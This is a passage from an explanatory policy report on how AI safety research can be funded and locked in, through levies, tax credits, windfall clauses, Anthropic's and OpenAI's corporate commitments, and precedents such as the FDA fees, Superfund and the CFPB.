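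The link to share prices helps in good years, however, because the money available to check the industry grows with it. By contrast, CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million for three years while capital spending by the four largest technology companies roughly tripled.

Funders may also lose money when the researchers they support do their work well. Suppose a foundation owns $10 billion of AI shares and gives $20 million to a group whose findings lead a government to delay a new model. If the shares fall by 2% as a result, the foundation loses $200 million, ten times the grant. Its staff may still welcome the findings, but they will have less money for other grants.

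Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and KSL reports that the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally. Their giving would still depend on Anthropic's share price unless the nonprofit sold the shares. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. Redwood investigated OpenAI, which is Anthropic's main rival. None of this is evidence that a funder influenced the investigation, but anyone who dislikes the findings can easily use these ties to dismiss them.

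Foundations could reduce their exposure by selling AI shares early or paying several years of a grant in advance. Research groups could look for more donors, though this would not make them much safer if the donors all held Anthropic shares. The head of one animal charity told the Associated Press that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to give where money does the most good, have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. One of the movement's leading backers had been Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to prison for cryptocurrency fraud.

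### Levies and matched funds

Governments could change what a company pays for shared research, or what it gets back. Any such policy needs a definition of safety research, and if the definition is loose, a company can meet it by relabelling work it already does. This need not be dishonest, since an accountant could reasonably put the salaries of engineers who train a model to follow instructions under either safety or product development.

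A levy solves the four companies' problem most directly. If the law makes each company pay a dollar into a common research fund, each gets $1.60 back. Because the money leaves their hands, the companies have little chance to relabel other work as safety work, unless the law lets them deduct the cost of their own safety work from what they owe.

The government could do the relabelling instead. Gates and Szakal would use a larger CAISI budget to test whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological threats, but also to speed up innovation and promote "global adoption of American AI". If a safety levy had a similarly broad purpose, officials could spend it on helping companies sell their products abroad.

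With matched funding, a government or foundation adds money whenever a company contributes. If each dollar of research returns 40 cents to the company, a one-for-one match turns its dollar into two dollars of research that return 80 cents, so it still holds back. It breaks even only when outsiders add $1.50 for every dollar. The match therefore has to be generous, or the research has to be more useful to the company than in this example.

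A company could also ask the government to match spending it had already planned. If it offers a $10 million evaluation that it would have run anyway and the government adds $10 million, total spending rises by $10 million, although the programme reports $20 million. The gap can be wider for gifts in kind. At Anthropic's margins, $10 million of model credits might cost about $1.5 million to supply, yet could attract $10 million of public money if the government matched their list price.

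### The 25% tax credit

In 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, companies would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year and publish their findings. The group said the credit would help companies put safety ahead of the pressure to move fast. According to Axios, lawmakers were likely to accept a financial incentive more readily than regulation, in which Republicans had almost no interest. Congress passed that year's tax package without the credit.

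A 25% credit would not be enough to persuade the four companies to fund the research. It would cut the cost of a dollar of research to 75 cents, but the company paying for it would still get only 40 cents back. The credit would have to exceed 60% to make the research worth funding. A 25% credit would affect only research that returns between 75 cents and a dollar to the company that pays for it, and most of that would probably concern the company's own products. A credit would also be of little immediate use to a developer with no taxable profit.

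Companies could have relabelled existing work as safety research, because the proposal covered bias, data privacy and transparency as well as attacks on AI systems. A bank that already studied how to keep customers' details out of its models might qualify. Companies could also benefit from the rule on increased spending by moving existing work into their safety budgets. For example, a company that spent $100 million on safety last year might move an existing $1 million privacy team into the same budget. It would receive $250,000 if the credit applied only to the increase, or $25.25 million if it applied to the whole $101 million, without doing any new research.

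The requirement to publish is the best safeguard in the proposal, since outside researchers could judge whether the results were useful. Companies could still publish their least valuable work and keep the rest private. They would also have good reason to withhold some findings, such as a reliable way to make a model help with an attack.

### A required share of research

In October 2023, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper by the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Three years later, no American law requires a minimum share, though New York's RAISE Act makes large developers report on safety. Developers do not publish their safety budgets, so outsiders cannot tell how close any of them comes to a third.

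Requiring companies to spend a set share of their research budgets on safety would give them the strongest reason to relabel other work as safety, because so much money would depend on the definition. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion a year on research, including $150 million on shared safety research, $500 million on making its models follow instructions and $250 million on preventing theft and misuse. If the required share were a third and only the shared research counted, the developer would have to spend another $850 million on it. If all three counted, it would have to spend only $100 million more.

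The share of a public budget that goes to safety also depends on what is counted. In a British package of more than £700 million in autumn 2026, techUK counted more than £415 million, almost 60%, as funding for AI security. But that included cyber defence and a centre for finding weaknesses in national infrastructure. Only £120 million, about 17% of the package, was for the AI Security Institute.

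How much a company's pledged share provides also depends on the total it is calculated from. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI far more capable than people. Even if the company had kept the promise in full, that amount would have become a smaller part of its total compute as it bought more chips. OpenAI disbanded the research team in May 2024.

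A law could avoid some of these arguments by requiring companies to give a public evaluator a set number of hours on their computers before releasing a model. Officials could count the hours without deciding which of a company's engineers work on safety. The evaluator would still need staff to run the tests, and CAISI's current budget pays for very few.

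## How companies bind themselves to share gains and fund safety

Companies can also make commitments without a law. Since 2019, leading AI developers have promised to limit their investors' returns, set aside compute for safety research and give away shares. A promise is least reliable when the company making it will later be stronger than the people relying on it, so it matters how hard the promise would be to undo and who could object.

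| Device | What it takes to undo it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Another statement | No court; staff, customers and voters can protest |
| Board policy | A vote of the directors | The directors themselves |
| Charter term | A vote of directors and shareholders, sometimes a large majority | Shareholders |
| Contract | The other party's consent, or payment of damages | The other party |
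| Transfer of shares to a separate owner | The new owner's agreement to return them | The new owner |

The categories are only a guide, because a contract can let the company back out, and a transfer does little to bind the company if it controls the new owner.

### Public statements

In 2023, OpenAI publicly pledged a fifth of its compute to safety research over four years, but did not specify how much the research team would get in any one year. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as one of the team's two leaders, wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

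Because the four years had not ended, nobody could name a date when OpenAI had broken its promise. A promise to provide a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter would have been easier to check, though outsiders could not have enforced that either.

The White House agreement of September 2026 was described as "morally binding". A moral obligation gives nobody grounds to sue, so the agreement is legally no stronger than a public statement. Officials could still punish a company that breaks its word by withholding government contracts or permits. But a president may choose not to, and the next president may not care about the agreement.

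The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed in November, is no stronger. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company that skipped a test could say testing was not appropriate, so a breach would be hard to prove. Google and Meta did not sign, so a signatory that delayed a model for tests could lose customers to them.

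A company's public statements constrain it somewhat. OpenAI's president cancelled a political gift in 2026 after his staff objected. Investors in a listed company can also sue over statements that misled them. The risk of a lawsuit gives executives a reason not to lie about what the company is doing now, but it does little to stop them from honestly changing their plans.

### Board policies

A company can't easily drop a written policy quietly, because directors have to approve changes and outsiders can compare the published versions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more capable. Under the original version, Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities.

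The company has revised the policy several times. In May 2025, days before it released the first model that needed a stricter security standard, it removed theft by skilled insiders from that standard's scope. In February 2026 it gave up the promise to pause unilaterally, and separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share-sale documents that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow the development of advanced models unless the rest of the industry did too.

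Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a developer that stops alone leaves the field to less careful ones. That may well be right, and it is also why a leading company in the earlier example refused to delay for a rival that would not delay in turn. But this means that the policy restrained Anthropic only while Anthropic thought the restraint worthwhile, and people who had relied on the pause had no vote on removing it.

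### Charter terms and Anthropic's trust

A charter is a company's founding legal document, and shareholders normally have to approve changes to it. Anthropic's charter makes it a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic has already reworded that purpose, which in 2021 was to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026) and now refers to humanity's long-term benefit. The new wording makes little practical difference, but a company can change more important terms in the same way if its voting shareholders agree.

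The public cannot enforce a company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which pushes directors towards stockholders' financial interests. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets stockholders of a listed company sue over how directors balance those interests against the public benefit if they hold 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. A charity could buy enough shares to sue, but judges rarely overturn an informed decision by directors who had no personal interest in it.

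Anthropic gave outsiders power over who sits on its board through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of stock that can elect some of the directors but has almost no claim on profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a gradual transfer in which the trustees would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. By the share offering in November 2026, the trust could elect four of seven, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The trust has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant at the time, and the trustees choose their own successors.

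Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, describes the trustees as people with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. If the directors cut the safety budget to raise profits, the trustees could replace a majority of the directors but could not restore the budget themselves, because directors and managers run the company.

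The founders hold the other main source of power. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the remaining three directors. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of them would normally decide. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock but have no general vote, so they cannot use their shares to make the founders put profit ahead of safety. Outside shareholders who wanted more spending on safety could not outvote the founders either.

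The trust's designers wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that a large majority of stockholders can change it, and that the required majority grows over time as the technology becomes more powerful. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trustees. Many founders and employees believe in the company's mission, and the founders have promised to give away most of their shares. But they have far more money at stake in Anthropic's success than the trustees do, and they would be deciding whether to keep a body meant to be free of that financial interest.

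### Contracts

Anthropic's firmest promises are in its long-term contracts with compute suppliers. Zinner describes terms that set when Anthropic can draw on suppliers' financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. The chip maker AMD, for example, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in stages, as Anthropic received and used AMD's chips. Each side can see whether the other has kept to the contract, and each has lawyers and a financial reason to complain if it hasn't.

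Some charitable promises are also made to specific people. Anthropic matches shares that its employees pledge to charity, at up to three to one for longer-serving staff. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has reserved more than 550 million shares for these matches. An employee who has pledged shares has a record of the offer and would notice if the match did not arrive. The company also wants to keep that employee, so it is more likely to keep this promise than a general one to humanity.

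### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit by contract to donate part of any future profits so large that only a transformative advance in AI could produce them. The donations would benefit people broadly and, in particular, reduce harm from the AI that earned the profits.

The payment works like income tax, with higher rates on higher brackets of annual profit. The brackets are set as percentages of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

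| Slice of annual profit, as a share of world output | Portion the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion of profit, 1% of the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, slightly less than a tenth of its profit.

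Companies closer to today's size would pay very little. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with $300 billion in annual profit would owe $2 billion. These small payments are meant to test the arrangement and show whether the company intends to honour it before much money is involved. Each rate would apply only to the profit within its bracket, so a company would always keep at least half of any extra profit and have no reason to hold its profits down.

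#### Why directors could agree to it

Directors of an American company have a duty to act in its interests, so shareholders might object to a promise to give away half a trillion dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues defend such a promise by citing the business judgment rule, under which courts defer to managers' reasonable decisions, including donations that might improve the company's standing. Courts judge such decisions by what directors knew at the time.

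*The Windfall Clause* compares its proposed clause to share options. In 2005, when Facebook was worth about $100 million, it gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The grant was reasonable at the time because nobody knew that Facebook would succeed, even though $5.3 billion would have been absurd pay for such a small company.

The argument therefore depends on the promise being cheap when the company makes it. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060. They put the expected cost at about $650 million after discounting future payments by 10% a year, which is some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Their figure looks too low, because at that discount rate the payments would be worth about $108 billion in 2019, and 1% of that is $1.1 billion. A large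 technology company could afford either sum.

Waiting makes the clause harder to justify. If directors thought the chance was 20%, the expected cost would be 20 times as high, and higher still if they expected the profits well before 2060. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November 2026, so they already expected enormous profits. A public benefit corporation can make such a promise more freely because its directors do not have to put shareholders first, but its shareholders would still notice the cost.

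#### Objections

Some critics would rather have governments tax the profits and let elected politicians spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall. They defend the clause partly because it requires the agreement of individual companies instead of a political majority, and partly because the money could be spent abroad. An American tax on an American developer would probably pay for American programmes, while a translator in Kenya could lose work to that developer's model. A company could write the clause so that its payments fell if taxes took more than a set amount.

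The other worry is that companies would avoid paying. Payments under the clause depend on reported profit, which a company can move to a subsidiary or reduce by spending more. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting and monitoring would prevent some of this, but admit that the clause could not by itself stop a company determined to break its commitments.

Any such contract also needs another party with the will and money to sue. If the recipient is a charity run by the company's own directors, the same people would decide whether the company pays and whether the charity sues if it doesn't.

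### Sharing the prize with rivals

The sharing discussed so far is meant to help people who lose income. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that sharing gains among rivals could also make AI safer by removing their reason to hurry. In his model, two rivals, mainly meant to represent the United States and China, race to deploy AI that can do all human cognitive work.

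Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, whoever deploys first wins a prize worth V. If not, each rival loses 200 in a disaster, including the one that waited. Deploying costs 8. The leader then expects 0.8V − 40 − 8, and the follower expects −40.

The expected loss from disaster, 40, is the same whether the leader goes first or second, so doubling it would not slow the race. Going first is better whenever 0.8V is more than 8, or V is above 10, but the leader expects to gain overall only if V is above 60. With a prize of 50, it expects to lose 8 and deploys anyway, because it would expect to lose 40 if its rival went first. Tan calls the range between 10 and 60, in which rivals rush into an expected loss, the "suicide region".

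Counting the harm to both rivals, deployment is worthwhile only if V is above 110. Now suppose the winner has to give the other side a share S of the prize. The point at which going first becomes attractive rises to:

V = 8 ÷ (0.8 × (1 − 2S))

If the share S is 25%, the threshold doubles from 10 to 20. A share of about 45% raises it to 110, where the private decision matches the one that is best for both sides. With an equal split, neither side gains by going first, so each can wait for more safety research.

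Tan suggests using a windfall clause, but O'Keefe and colleagues' version would not work here because it pays the public, so a rival that lost the race would still get little. If the winner in this example gave a tenth of the prize to charity, the threshold would rise only from 10 to about 11. Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic is closer to the sharing required in the model, because Google would gain automatically if Anthropic won. But that stake is far below 45%, and Anthropic has no comparable claim on Google's success.

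A rival that believes it is more careful than the other has another reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and the other side's only 70%. By going first it expects to avoid an extra 20 in damage, which is more than the 8 that deployment costs, so it would go first even if the prize were split equally or there were no prize. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

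The result depends on the assumption that if one side waits, the other will deploy at once. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two sides that can still choose whether to race may both hold back if the expected disaster outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan's own model describes a race already under way. A developer that could see its rival was years behind would also have time to wait, which is partly why Tan recommends independent monitoring.

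Prize-sharing has the same weakness as other promises about the future, because the winner would have to pay after winning. Tan also proposes that developers deposit money with an independent body before deployment and forfeit it if their system is unsafe. In the example, a deposit of 100 would raise the threshold from 10 to 35. Raising it to 110 would take a deposit of 400, twice the cost of the disaster to each rival. Tan acknowledges that no company or country could deposit that much against a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still slow the race somewhat.

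### OpenAI's change from a profit cap to a shareholding

OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, adopted something like a windfall clause in 2019, when it set up a company under the nonprofit's control that could raise money from investors. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

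The cap lasted six years, until October 2025, when OpenAI converted its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no limit on returns. OpenAI had argued that a cap made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate but not when several were competing. In exchange, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI did not announce how many shares the warrant covers.

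Whether the public gained from the exchange depends on how rich the company becomes. Suppose investors could receive at most 1,000 in total under the cap. If the company eventually produced 500 for its owners, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap but gets 130 with a 26% stake. If it produced 3,000, the nonprofit would have received 2,000 under the cap but now gets 780, plus whatever the warrant adds. Without the warrant, the break-even point is about 1,350. The nonprofit gave up most of its claim on an extreme windfall, which the cap was meant to secure, and immediately got a valuable asset in return.

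OpenAI could not cancel its cap on investors' profits as easily as it could retract a public statement, because charity law protects a nonprofit's assets. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who enforce that law, negotiated conditions before allowing the change. The foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. But the boards of the foundation and the company had mostly the same members, so nobody fully independent bargained for the nonprofit.

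The foundation said it would spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI, but did not set a deadline or divide the money between the two. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* a first commitment of $1 billion in 2026. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. Selling new shares to outsiders will reduce the foundation's percentage stake, though not necessarily its value.

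### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced a fund of its own a month before its share offering. The company would commit 5% of its shares to the fund if stockholders approved, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund could give money to established charities or directly to groups of people, such as workers affected by AI, but could not use its shares for lobbying or political gifts.

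Anthropic did not disclose the baseline at first. Faisal later said it was $83, the share offering price, and that the first increase comes at $124.50. If each step is 50% above the last and the number of shares stays the same, the fund grows as follows.

| Share price | Company's value, with the baseline as 100 | Fund's stake if the board always agrees | Value of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
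| $124.50 | 150 | 7% | 10.5 |
| $186.75 | 225 | 9% | 20.3 |
| $280 | 338 | 11% | 37.1 |
| $420 | 506 | 13% | 65.8 |
| $630 | 759 | 15% | 113.9 |
| $830 | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |

At ten times the baseline, the fund could therefore hold at most 15%, worth 150, because the next increase would come at about 11.4 times. Without the board's additions, it would still hold 5%, worth 50. Two-thirds of that maximum would depend on additions that the board has not made and need not make. Each addition would also cost more than the one before, and the last 2% in the table would be worth about 15 when added, three times the whole fund at the start.

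The announcement could also be read more generously, with each step equal to half of the original baseline. The company would then pass 18 steps by the time it was worth ten times its starting value, and the stake could reach 41%. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* noted that Anthropic had not explained how it would calculate the milestones or whether there was a ceiling.

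The formula is tied to the share price, which is harder to hide from the public than profit. Payments also start at a far lower level of success than under the windfall clause, which would have Anthropic owe nothing today. On paper, this is one of the largest commitments any company has made to share its gains.

#### Who owns the fund

The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Suppose the fund holds 5 of Anthropic's 100 shares. If Anthropic pays a $100 dividend, the fund receives $5, but Anthropic still owns that money because it owns the fund. If a later board closed the fund, the shares would return to Anthropic, and its other shareholders would again own the whole company. The public gets nothing until the fund gives some of its assets away.

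Anthropic chose this form so that it could pay individuals as well as charities. The form also spares it a foundation's duties, such as giving away at least 5% of its endowment, and requires less disclosure. But Anthropic can claim a tax deduction only when shares reach a public charity. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that Anthropic had mostly announced plans and had not yet done much.

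Setting aside shares for the fund is closer to a board policy than to a transfer, judging by what it would take to undo. The fund's main protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the directors who will control the fund. A separate charity with its own board would be much harder to close, and would have grounds to object if Anthropic tried to take the shares back.

The fund is also more a promise to share gains than to pay for safety. Anthropic said it keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Its managers and directors therefore still decide how much to spend on safety.

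#### After the share offering

On 22 November, after Anthropic's shares had begun trading, the Associated Press still described the 5% stake as something the company planned to give away. Faisal put the stake at about 847 million non-voting shares, worth roughly $80 billion at $95 each, but reported that Anthropic had not yet given any of it away or published full rules for running the fund. If stockholder approval goes to a general vote, the founders' single share can decide it.

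The company says about 20% of its shares are dedicated to the public good, but some of those commitments are more binding than others. The fund accounts for 5%, and the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares accounts for about 7.5%. Most of the rest comes from employees' pledges and the company's matching shares. The founders' pledge is a personal promise, which each founder could delay or reinterpret until the shares reach a charity.

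The fund will also need cash. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic does not expect to pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares or give them away directly, and the value of its grants would depend on the share price at the time. International Business Times' *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* reports that the shares closed at $82.79 on 25 November. That was 21 cents below the baseline, and the price would have to rise by half before the board could decide on the first extra 2%.

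## How governments bind themselves to fund safety

A company can end a safety programme when its directors change their minds. A government can make the funding compulsory, but a later legislature can repeal the law. The US Supreme Court wrote in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that one legislature cannot limit the powers of the next. In Britain, Parliament can repeal almost any law passed by an earlier one.

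The same case established an exception. Georgia's legislators, many of whom had taken bribes, sold a huge tract of land in 1795, and a new legislature cancelled the sale a year later. The court ruled that Georgia could not take the land back from people who had since bought it in good faith. Legislators can change policy freely, but they have more trouble recovering property or escaping a contract, because owners and contractors can sue.

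### What makes a funding law harder to undo

How secure safety funding is depends largely on what happens if legislators do nothing. Congress votes every year on the budget of CAISI, the American AI testing centre, so opponents can hold it down by blocking an increase. A levy with no expiry date continues until Congress votes to end it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators could block a larger safety budget, but 41 could also block the repeal of a levy. A tax is less secure, because Congress can cut it through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority.

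Legislators can add other obstacles:

- An earmarked levy may pay only for its stated purpose, so legislators who want the money for something else have to change the law in public.
- A trust fund keeps unspent revenue in a separate account for later years.
- An independent agency with its own income can keep working when legislators refuse to pass its budget.
- A funding floor links two sources of money, so that cutting one below an agreed amount also stops the other.
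- A treaty gives foreign governments grounds to object.

### The Nuclear Waste Fund

Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, the owners of American nuclear power stations paid a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour they sold. In return, the Department of Energy was to start taking away their spent fuel and burying it in 1998. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear power a year paid $10 towards this through its bills, and the utilities together paid about $750 million a year.

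The government never opened a burial site. Congress decided in 1987 to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the state fought the plan, and the Obama administration abandoned it while Harry Reid of Nevada was Senate majority leader. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that the department could not keep charging for a service it had no plan to provide. The department stopped collecting the fee in May 2014, and the fund has since grown with interest to more than $40 billion.

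Budget rules gave Congress a reason to leave the fees unspent. The fees came in automatically and reduced the deficit, but spending them required an annual vote and counted towards a limit on spending approved this way. If utilities paid $750 million and Congress spent $200 million on Yucca Mountain, the deficit was $550 million smaller. Spending another $100 million on the site would have left $100 million less for other programs under the limit, such as medical research, however much the fund held.

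But the utilities had signed contracts, and they sued when the department missed the 1998 deadline. By 2023 the government had paid them more than $10 billion in damages. The money came from a permanent account for court judgments, so no committee had to cut a programme to pay it, and Congress had little reason to finish the work the department had promised.

### The Superfund taxes

Congress set up the Superfund in 1980 to clean up toxic waste sites, including those whose polluters had gone bankrupt or disappeared. Taxes on crude oil and chemicals paid into it, and in 1986 Congress added a tax on large companies' profits. All of these taxes had an expiry date, so opponents only had to prevent a renewal, and Congress let the taxes lapse at the end of 1995.

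The programme used up its savings by about 2003 and then relied almost entirely on general taxes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the programme's annual appropriation fell from about $2 billion in 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013, after adjusting for inflation.

Congress brought back the chemical taxes in July 2022 and the oil tax in January 2023, at 16.4 cents a barrel. A refinery that processes 100,000 barrels a day would pay about $6 million a year. This time Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency spend the revenue without an annual vote. Then, in the 2024 budget, it cut the programme's ordinary appropriation from about $1.28 billion to about $540 million because the tax money was available. Although the new revenue was earmarked for the programme, much of it replaced money the programme already had.

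### Drug companies' fees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the agency fees to hire more reviewers. In fiscal 2026, the fee for an application that relied on clinical trials was about $4.7 million. To stop Congress from using the fees as an excuse to cut its own contribution, the law lets the FDA collect and spend them only if its ordinary appropriation stays above a past level, adjusted for inflation, and the agency spends a minimum amount of that appropriation on drug reviews.

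Suppose the floor is $400 million and the fees bring in $1 billion. If Congress cut the appropriation from $400 million to $390 million, it would save $10 million and cost the FDA $1 billion in fees. Drug companies, which lobby more effectively than patients do, would object because their applications would wait longer.

The fees sped up reviews. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office reported that the median time to approve a standard drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. It also found that the FDA had cut staff in other areas to keep spending the required minimum on drug reviews, which shows that a spending floor for one programme can lead to cuts in others.

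Companies also influence what their fees buy. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, next by September 2027, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry beforehand. For the first ten years, the fees could pay for approving drugs but not for monitoring them once patients were taking them.

### The tobacco settlement

In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers settled lawsuits with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that. The states had sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, but the agreement let legislatures spend the money as they liked. Many used it for roads, schools and gaps in their budgets. Some sold bonds backed by future payments, which left less money for later legislatures.

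States planned to spend $728.6 million on preventing smoking and helping people quit in fiscal 2024. That was 2.8% of their $25.9 billion in settlement payments and tobacco taxes that year, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which wants states to do more.

The tobacco settlement payments have lasted because a contract requires them and the states gain revenue from enforcing it. But they also gave the states a stake in the cigarette makers' survival. In 2003, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict. Attorneys general from other states urged the court to reduce the bond, because a bankrupt company would stop paying them. A safety agency funded by AI revenue could become similarly reluctant to see a large developer fail.

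Part of the settlement did go to prevention, by paying for a new foundation, with its own board, that ran a national advertising campaign against teenage smoking. But after 2003, most payments to the foundation depended on the companies in the settlement keeping at least 99.05% of the cigarette market. Smaller rivals took enough sales to push them below that share, so those payments ended.

### Britain's gambling levy

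Since 2005, British law has allowed ministers to charge gambling companies for research and treatment, but for almost 20 years ministers relied on voluntary contributions. Licence conditions required companies to donate to approved organisations but did not set an amount, and some gave as little as £1. The main recipient, the charity GambleAware, received about £50 million a year towards the end of this system, mostly from a few large firms. Researchers and clinicians complained that companies could influence the work by choosing whom to fund.

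A compulsory levy replaced the donations in April 2025. Gambling companies pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying winners, and online casinos and online bookmakers pay the top rate. An online bookmaker that keeps £500 million owes £5.5 million. The government expected the levy to raise £90 million to £100 million a year, and decided to spend half on treatment, 30% on prevention and 20% on research.

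The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, collects the levy, so companies no longer choose the recipients. The law limits spending to gambling harm, but ministers decide how to divide the money and could shift it from research to treatment without asking Parliament to change the Act. The levy is too new to show whether it will survive a change of government.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

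Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 to police lenders. It wanted to protect the bureau's budget from their lobbying, so it had the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, fund the bureau. The bureau's director requests what it needs, up to 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating costs, adjusted for inflation. That limit was about $823 million in 2025.

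Payday lenders argued that the arrangement was unconstitutional because Congress had not made a proper appropriation. The Supreme Court disagreed, 7-2, in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which the government may spend it. A law that funded AI testing from a levy, without annual votes, would probably meet that standard.

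The ruling did not stop the bureau's own leaders from refusing its funding. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter, and the administration tried to dismiss most of the staff. In July Congress used the simple-majority budget procedure to lower the bureau's funding limit from 12% to 6.5%, or about $446 million. Government lawyers then argued that the Federal Reserve had no earnings to hand over because it had been making losses. A federal judge rejected this argument in December, and Vought requested $145 million in January 2026.

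### Which features protected the money

The six arrangements differ in who could stop the money and who would have complained.

| Arrangement | Could the agency spend without an annual vote? | Did the law fix the purpose? | Who lost if the money stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Waste Fund | No | Yes | Utilities, which received damages instead |
| Superfund taxes before 1996 | No | Yes | People living near waste sites |
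| FDA fees | No, and Congress must renew them every five years | Yes | Drug companies waiting for approval |
| Tobacco settlement | State legislatures decide | No | State treasuries |
| British gambling levy | Yes, with ministers' consent | Yes | Clinics and researchers |
| CFPB | Yes, if its director asks | Yes | Borrowers |

The tobacco money shows that a fixed purpose mattered, but a fixed purpose was not enough for the nuclear fund, because Congress could keep the fees without spending them. Automatic spending helped the CFPB for more than a decade, but it failed when the person entitled to request the money did not want it.

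The FDA's fees have lasted even though Congress can end them by not renewing them. The drug companies that pay the fees also defend them, because they gain from a well-staffed reviewer. The people who lived near waste sites were too scattered, and had too little money, to defend the Superfund in the same way. Six well-known American and British cases cannot prove that these features decided the outcomes, but the mechanisms are specific enough that a proposed AI law can be checked for them.

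### What the state AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models, but none requires a fixed amount of safety spending. New York's RAISE Act and the California and Illinois laws use the same revenue threshold and cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents.

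The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is officially labeled "Appropriation: NO", meaning it provides no money. It plans CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but those provisions take effect only if a later budget funds them. According to the text in Counsel Stack, a legal database, the planning group is to estimate the cluster's cost and suggest sources of funding.

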